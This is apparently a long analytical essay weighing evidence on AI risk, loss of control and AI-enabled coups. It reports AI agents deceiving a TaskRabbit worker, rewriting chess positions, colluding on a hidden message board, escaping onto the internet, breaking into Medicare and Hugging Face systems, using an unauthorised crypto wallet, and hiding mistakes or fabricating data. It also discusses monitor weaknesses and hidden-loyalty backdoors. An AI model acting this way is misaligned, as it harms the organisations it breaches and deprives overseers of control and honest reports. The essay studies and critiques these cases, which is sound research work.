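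Some other evidence from this period is weaker than its reputation suggests. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess is stronger evidence. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which is hard to explain as a mistake in play.

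Summerfield and colleagues also propose a control for experiments on shutdown. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better, and see whether it wavers. If it does, then a model that wavers over a shutdown command may simply be handling contradictory instructions badly, and the result may seem frightening only because the instructions concern shutdown. This control is sensible and would help explain the behaviour, but it would not make the behaviour safe, because someone who needs to stop a system has a problem whether it ignores the command out of confusion or for some other reason.

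They also object to these studies saying that models "understand" that they are scheming or are "willing" to do harm. They suggest thinking of a model as an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison works well for a fictional company with fictional emails, but less well once the model has access to real computers, because someone who breaks into a real house while playing a burglar has still broken into it.

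Researchers who run such experiments usually claim less for them than the headlines do. In a similar experiment, a model made an insider trade and then lied about it to its manager. The researchers called the result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice. An existence proof can refute the claim that a model would never do such a thing, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

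Another reply is that the experiments were never the main reason for concern. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned", linking to the blackmail study as an example of "some issues". He remained very worried about future models. Showing that the models of 2025 were mostly well behaved therefore doesn't contradict him, although he then needs an argument for why things would get worse.

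METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compiled a catalogue of misbehaving agents that directly addresses the criticism about staged scenes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes any test designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes more than 100 solutions in which METR judged that a model had cheated, 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use, and two incidents that companies reported anonymously. METR found the incidents hard to grade because companies often published few details.

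### The incidents of 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of AI models on cybersecurity questions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the models began to collude on how to cheat, exchanging notes on a hidden message board inside the company's systems throughout May and June. They eventually reached the internet. OpenAI's staff noticed nothing for weeks. After discovering the activity, they cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the models got out again undetected. OpenAI shut them down only after they broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

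OpenAI afterwards began to publish reports of similar cases. It released six in mid-September, all from training or evaluation. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that these included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data. By 16 October there were 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI often learned of them months later. In one case that OpenAI classed as critical, an agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. Both models expressed doubts in their written reasoning about whether this was allowed or ethical, but went ahead.

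The hospital case also shows how training could have encouraged such behaviour. A second AI model was grading the agent's answers and marked some correct even though the agent had no right to the data. If a grader does not detect cheating, it rewards the result, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. Yoshua Bengio gave the same explanation for the Hugging Face break-in. In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, an automated grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

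The Australian case is the best documented, because the government had to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who said when he announced the breach that no personal information was "believed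 to have been accessed at this stage".

Anthropic reported similar problems in September, when it described four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected it to the open internet. These incidents are weaker evidence of unintended goals than the Medicare breach, partly because Claude had false information about where it was. Breaking into computers is also a normal part of a cybersecurity test, whereas research on medical spending doesn't require it.

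A test by the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues work, falls somewhere in between. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, this time with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This at least gives a rate, which *Lessons from a Chimp* recommends that researchers report alongside any striking example. But it covers only one exercise with the safeguards off, and a customer using a released model would be in a very different situation.

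### What the incidents add to the argument

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, thinks the incidents show much less than the alarmed coverage suggested. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls the public debate a "clown show" and dismisses as "complete and absolute nonsense" the idea that AI systems will come alive, realise people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He does think agents are more dangerous than chatbots, and he would rather people worried about near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

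Much of the record supports him. The known damage was small. Reporters found that OpenAI's agents had also been using about ten other websites to communicate, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* noted that the agents had not hacked these sites and that their posts were closer to spam. Most of the recorded misbehaviour was aimed at completing a task or improving a test score. An agent that steals hospital statistics to answer a question about hospitals has used a bad method, but it hasn't shown any goal beyond answering the question.

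Kaplan, however, argues against the idea of a conscious rebellion, and none of the five steps requires one. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) handles this better. It objects that the word "rogue" anthropomorphizes AI and hides the real issues, but it also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down. Someone can drop the talk of rebellion and still be troubled that agents broke into computers without being asked to.

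The alarmed reading errs in the other direction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Nate Soares writing as So8res, and Sabien, 2026), an essay for the first anniversary of the book of that name, repeats a description of OpenAI's agents as a series of secret "civilizations" that chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. The same kind of interpretation led people to see poetry in the signs of Washoe, a chimpanzee taught sign language. The transcripts may read that way, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of leaders and mortality.

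Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the reports to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one can assume there are more behind the wall. The evidence for this differs by company, but he was right about OpenAI. The company's own list of incidents kept growing, and outsiders found others it had not announced, including a German wiki to which its agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. It said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Fortune (2026) credits a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective with finding further sites.

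The comparison did worse at Anthropic. After its first search missed one of the four incidents, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about how common serious break-ins were, although Anthropic was checking its own models with help from one of them.

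The incidents strengthen some steps of the argument much more than others. They are good evidence that training can produce behaviour developers do not want, and that companies give agents more access than they mean to. They are weaker evidence that models seek resources, since the agents took what they needed for the task and nobody has shown that they kept accumulating more. Correction failed for weeks at OpenAI but then succeeded, and nothing that happened in 2026 was evidence of an irreversible failure.

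### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It reasons that the models probably can't do much in secret, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If such hidden misalignment did exist throughout a model's behaviour, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being neither very good at deception nor badly misaligned.

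METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

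The review has its own limits. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and it relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR says the company redacted nothing and none of the review's conclusions changed. The review is hardly flattering to Anthropic, even though an evaluator that depends on a company for access might be tempted to go easy on it.

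METR's verdict counts against warnings that the models of mid-2026 were about to cause a catastrophe. In February, Bengio and colleagues had likewise judged in the International AI Safety Report that existing systems fell well short of the abilities needed for loss of control. The verdict is much less reassuring about later models, because a model that is harmless only because it lacks ability becomes dangerous as it grows more capable, unless something else about it changes too.

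METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also judged the risk low partly because Claude Opus 4's capabilities were limited. A year later, the models could do far more. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that help with AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

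This trend may not continue, however, because safeguards and training may improve along with capabilities, which could make a more powerful model safer than a weaker one. Nobody knows how to check this well. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a good score means that the model is safe or that training has taught it to pass the test. This uncertainty weakens confident reassurances and, equally, claims to know that the next model will be the dangerous one.

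### Whether there would be many chances to intervene

Many critics accept that an AI might have bad goals but expect people to stop it in time. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and collect several versions. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until machines ran the entire economy, which is a long way off. An AI that understood this would want to keep people alive. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and start turning the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of an existential risk from AI, though mainly through malicious use.)

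Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. They say a superintelligence, which they define as an intellect far better than humans in nearly every domain, could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, copy itself to other computers and prepare for any attempt to switch it off. This may well be true, but much of it follows from the definition, since our precautions will fail against an AI that we assume is better than us at everything, including defeating precautions. People would have to act before such an AI exists, and we can't learn anything about those earlier systems from this assumption.

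An AI that depends on people for electricity and chips has a reason not to kill everyone, at least for a while, but that doesn't give it a reason to obey them. People could stay alive and keep the power stations running even after losing the ability to correct the system.

Multiple checkpoints help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are five, and each would miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the system gets past all five about once in 100,000 attempts. But if all five can fail for the same reason, such as the system hiding behavior they need to see, it could get past them close to once in ten attempts.

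The events of 2026 offer a modest test of Schmidt's question of whether humans would notice. They did eventually, but OpenAI's staff took weeks to discover the hidden message board, and did not find three of the four cases the company published in October until August or September. Ordinary bureaucracy then delayed the response to the Medicare breach. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. None of these delays required the AI to be cunning. A slow response to a leak of statistics does little harm, but a plan to notice a problem and switch the AI off depends on people acting quickly.

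When OpenAI decided to shut the agents down, turning the computers off worked, and there is no sign that the agents could have prevented it. This is the best evidence for the critics, and people who cite the incidents as proof that control is already slipping away tend not to mention it.

Pinker's advice requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they build it and to agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic about this because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. But after the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to work on safety, Cotra reports. OpenAI also stopped giving models access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and said in September that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Australia set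 up a taskforce, and the incident strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted on their book's website that the public would get used to a series of small, worsening incidents, but people have reacted more strongly than that so far.

But they were reacting to agents that left evidence. The agents wrote down their doubts, posted thousands of messages on public websites and broke into a company that was bound to complain. A system better at hiding would have given people fewer chances to intervene, and they might not have realized it. The off switch worked in 2026 because the models were not yet capable enough to stop people from using it, and METR judged the risk to be low for much the same reason. A sufficiently capable model could therefore remove both reasons for calm at once.

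Both sides can measure how long it takes people to discover what an agent has done. In 2026, discovery took weeks or months in some cases. If that delay shrinks to hours as models improve, the critics will have a much stronger case that someone would intervene in time. The warnings will be harder to call alarmist if the delay grows, even when every incident up to then has been minor.

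## Concentration of power: the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, that one person or a small group could use obedient AI systems to seize power in a country, even an established democracy. They see this danger as closely related to an AI takeover, except that the superhuman AI seizes power for the few people who control it rather than for itself.

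### Why plotters have needed accomplices

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, begins with how coups work without AI. A plotter needs some soldiers to seize important buildings and the rest of the army to stay in its barracks. Afterwards he needs police and clerks. Any of these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building in August 1991, its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

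Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is only about 12% (0.9 to the twentieth power). If copies of one AI model hold all twenty posts, they will probably all decide the same way, and the chance could be close to 90%. Using copies can also work against the plotter, because a model that reliably refuses to take part in coups would refuse in all twenty posts. The risk therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model and who can change it.

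### Three routes to power

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him and put his orders above the law. Generals might resist handing weapons to such systems, but competition with other countries would push them to move quickly. He could start well before anyone builds robot soldiers, since loyal AI in government offices could watch opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda. Once he was in control, strikes would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and he could get rid of the people who had helped him.

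An executive with enough access at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in every test and serve him later. If an army then bought drones that ran on the model, he might need only a fraction of them to stage a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. A model that helped build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them. There is some evidence that training can hide behaviour in this way. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than carrying out a plan to overthrow a government, so the experiment supports only part of this scenario.

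The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest models. A few executives or officials could use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers, while everyone else had only weaker AI. They would not have to tamper with a model or win over an army at the start. This route depends heavily on the size of the lead, because several rivals with nearly the same abilities could defend themselves. Davidson and colleagues therefore worry most about a period in which AI speeds up AI research and whoever is ahead gets much further ahead.

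### Proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and into their contracts with governments. They want outside auditors to search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. They say security measures should apply even to a company's senior executives, and several independent bodies should have access to the strongest capabilities. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup, and give legislatures enough technical staff to oversee the executive branch.

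Most of these measures are old ideas from constitutions and banks, which have long avoided giving one person full control. Many are easy enough to be worth adopting even if a coup is very unlikely. But a head of state who wants obedient AI is also in a good position to block the rules. Audits have a technical weakness too, because a hidden loyalty designed to pass tests is at least as hard to find as the accidental misalignment that METR doubted Anthropic could rule out.

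### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose control of their societies without anyone plotting it. Its argument starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy and because institutions need their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Someone who wants coffee can get it because thousands of strangers earn money by supplying it, and he can pay for it because someone wants his work too.

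If AI does most of the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to faster competitors that don't. Voters could try to stop this through politics, but the companies that gain from it would have more and more money to influence politics and culture.

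In the milder version, people stay rich in absolute terms, but nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

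Oil states offer a partial comparison, since their governments can also fund themselves without taxing their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and it remained one, so a government does not automatically become undemocratic when it no longer needs its citizens' labour.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to advance while everything else decays. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. The assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI long before they lost the power to do so, or might cause enough disorder to interrupt its development.

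Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment has no culprits and no date, and safeguards against coups may do little to prevent it. Having many competing AI suppliers makes a coup harder, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition drives people out of decisions. Their scenario can be checked against labour's share of income. If that share stays near 60% as AI spreads, they will look wrong, and if it falls steadily towards zero, sceptics will find that hard to explain.

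### A forecast of democratic decline

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) about several dangers, including mass death and the decline of democracy. The question on democracy used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes only China and Russia as authoritarian among the world's ten largest economies. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

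If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of those eight would become authoritarian by 2040, bringing the total to four or more, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five. "Rapid" here means that by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. When no particular rate of AI progress was assumed, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same.

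The two answers measure different things, so they don't show that rapid AI raises the danger from nothing to 25%. Someone who expects no change can still think there is a substantial chance of one. The experts who gave high numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. But the question covered only how countries would be classified, not why, so a country that became authoritarian by 2040 would count even if AI had little to do with it.

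Democracies can decline without AI. V-Dem, a research institute that scores the world's political systems, reported in 2026 that the United States' score for liberal democracy had fallen by 24% in a single year, taking it from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries, and described a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index shows democracy stabilising worldwide, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, although the decline of the United States stands out there too. "Authoritarian" is the lowest of the index's four categories, so a country could lose many of its freedoms without counting towards the 25%.

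### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the US government and Anthropic clashed over surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, two subjects of such warnings. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei had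 gone further in his January essay, calling for firm limits on both to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, though departments such as Hegseth's had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

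The government had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. A senior official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions. Most people would not want an army to need a company's permission during an attack. An unelected company that could veto military decisions would also be a concentration of power.

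Anthropic had less control than this suggests. Its limits were only terms in a contract. It could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. Amodei had also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier. The government eventually conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

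Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the president and the Pentagon. The majority doubted the technology as well as the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, had seen "a spectacular overreach by the government".

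On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The department had already begun a fast-tracked switch to other companies' models, as Vincent (2026) described in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

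### What the dispute says about the warning

Nobody used AI to seize power in this episode, and the government asked only for lawful uses. Armies have always disliked suppliers who attach conditions, so a dispute like this was likely whether or not AI-enabled coups are a real danger, and it is very weak evidence that such a coup is coming.

The dispute is better evidence about the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues had recommended putting limits into government contracts, and Anthropic did something close to that. The government answered with a ban that threatened much of the company's business. It could do this because other companies were willing to take the work. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Davidson and colleagues also recommended buying military AI from several suppliers, which protects a country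 against one company's hidden loyalties. But the dispute showed that a government with several suppliers can choose whichever one sets the fewest conditions. Limits of this kind would last longer if a law imposed them on every supplier.

The older checks worked somewhat better. A judge ruled against the president, and the government had to defend its reasons in public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, from retired senior officers, and from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Coups have been difficult because people like these refused to cooperate. But the appeals court's decision kept Anthropic out of the department's systems, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the decision gives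 the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic is a party to the case, and the full court may still disagree with the ruling.

### Objections to the coup warning

Davidson and colleagues' warning covers executives with exclusive access to the best models, so it is hardly weakened by the objection that a few companies already have too much power. Critics who would call a future coup a distraction for that reason have a reasonable complaint about priorities. But dominating a market is very different from ruling a country, and in 2026 AI companies did not yet have power that a state could not take away. That year, one of the world's leading AI companies said no to the US government, and the next day the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

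A stronger objection is that coups need more than labour. To succeed, plotters have to convince everyone else that they have already won, which is why they so often try to seize the television station. They also need some claim to be the rightful government, and they need other countries to deal with them. Automating office work would not remove the millions of soldiers and armed citizens who could resist, and the defenders would have AI as well. A company executive who declared himself ruler of the United States would have enormous difficulty overcoming these obstacles, no matter how many drones he controlled.

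The objection has much less force against someone who already holds office. An elected president starts with a claim to rule, a chain of command and control of televised news conferences. He would need AI mainly to replace the officials and soldiers who might stop him from overreaching. The most believable version of the warning is therefore one in which a leader extends his powers a little at a time. That version is also the hardest to test, because leaders have done this for centuries without AI.

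### When one remedy makes the other danger worse

Proposed measures against loss of control of AI can make it easier for a small group to take power, and measures to prevent such a takeover can make loss of control more likely.

| Measure | Effect on loss of control | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to obey their operators | Makes mistakes easier to correct | Helps whoever gives the orders |
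| Train models to refuse unlawful orders | Leaves more to the model's own judgement, which may be wrong | Restores some of the soldier's power to refuse |
| Put all advanced AI development in one project | Ends the race and leaves fewer places to watch | Gives a few people the strongest models |
| Restrict access to the most capable models | Keeps them from careless users | Creates exclusive access |
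| Audit models for hidden aims | Can find goals that nobody intended | Can find loyalties that somebody planted |

Suppose someone puts the chance of permanently losing control at 10% and the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 2%, and treats these outcomes as mutually exclusive. A single national project might halve the first and triple the second. The total would fall from 12% to 11%, which makes the project look slightly worthwhile. If the chance of losing control started at only 5%, the total would rise from 7% to 8.5%, and the project would do harm. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to know whether the project would reduce the total risk, and the people who want to run it have an obvious reason to prefer the first set of numbers.

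Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary. This advice seems sensible, but it leaves open who decides when centralising is necessary. Governments have already begun to decide who may use the strongest models. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A security measure like this can also determine who has the most capable AI. Companies can also use safety rules to shut out competitors, a familiar worry about regulatory capture.

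The two dangers may also make each other worse. A commenter under Davidson and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong points out that a plotter would have to trust his AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, he would have given it an excellent opportunity to pursue them. So even someone who cares only about loss of control has a reason to worry about coups.

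A model could resolve part of the conflict by refusing to help with a coup but not resisting anyone who wanted to correct it or switch it off, much as a conscientious objector refuses to fight but doesn't attack his officers. This would preserve some of the protection human soldiers provide, but that protection would fail if the plotter could retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Outsiders would therefore need to check the training as well as the finished model. Audits are the only measure in the table that helps against both dangers, and they are probably the best place to start for people who can't agree on which danger is greater.

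### Whether people call this warning alarmist

No one has reliably counted how often people call either warning alarmist, and the scattered evidence is hard to interpret. Gary Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy but takes concentrated power seriously, though he is only one prominent critic. Davidson and colleagues called the risk of AI-enabled coups comparable to that of AI takeover but "much more neglected". If few people have heard a warning, few will call it alarmist, so a low number of complaints would not mean that critics found it more convincing.

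Officials did attack Anthropic in 2026. The district court's order quotes Trump calling it a "woke company" and Hegseth accusing it of "arrogance and betrayal", and in a heading of his January memorandum Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". These are complaints about motive and tone, and the officials were responding to Anthropic's refusal to drop two contract terms rather than to a prediction of a coup. The complaints therefore don't show whether people would call the coup warning alarmist if it were as famous as the extinction warning.

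## The 2023 extinction statement: its probabilities and the charge of distraction

The extinction warning owes much of its fame to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The statement said that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Dario Amodei also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but not from Meta.

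The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They explained in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

The 2023 statement could unite people who disagree about much else because it is short and gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. People who put the risk of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it in good conscience. This also makes the statement very hard to refute. Its one definite claim is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and the signatories were asking readers to accept a lot. Pandemics have killed many millions of people and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while AI had done nothing comparable by 2023. The comparison can still be fair if extinction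 from AI is likely enough, which is why so much of the argument since then has been about probabilities.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied in the magazine Undark. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them sincere, but he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or "circumvent our every effort to contain it". He also suspected that talk of extinction suited AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and costs them much less than dealing with the errors, bias, surveillance and job losses AI was already causing. If anyone acted on the statement, he expected vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

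Calo was partly wrong about what would follow. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up the body now called the AI Security Institute. His point about containment also looks weaker now, since OpenAI's agents twice got out onto the internet in 2026, although OpenAI eventually shut them down.

Swoboda and colleagues collect several similar replies. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, doubted the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then began warning of its dangers. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the public to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and complained that it drew attention away from more important things. Mitchell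 makes two independent charges, that the probability is tiny and that the warning is a distraction.

### The estimates

People who defend the statement often cite a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. According to the group's *FAQ*, it offered $50 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues to take the 2023 survey, and 2,778 responded. It asked each respondent, in one of three wordings, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

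The Forecasting Research Institute has asked narrower questions. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts spent months making forecasts and trying, mostly without success, to change each other's minds. It has since set up a standing panel, which it questioned in May and June 2026. A survey from February 2026 covers 59 people who attended a private summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields and agreed to have their answers published.

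| Date | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters and AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.4% for superforecasters, 3% for experts |
| 2022 | The same people | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% for superforecasters, 12% for experts |
| 2023 | 1,321 of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16% |
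| Late 2025 | 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | A given AI risk causes, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| May and June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
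| May and June 2026 | The same panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

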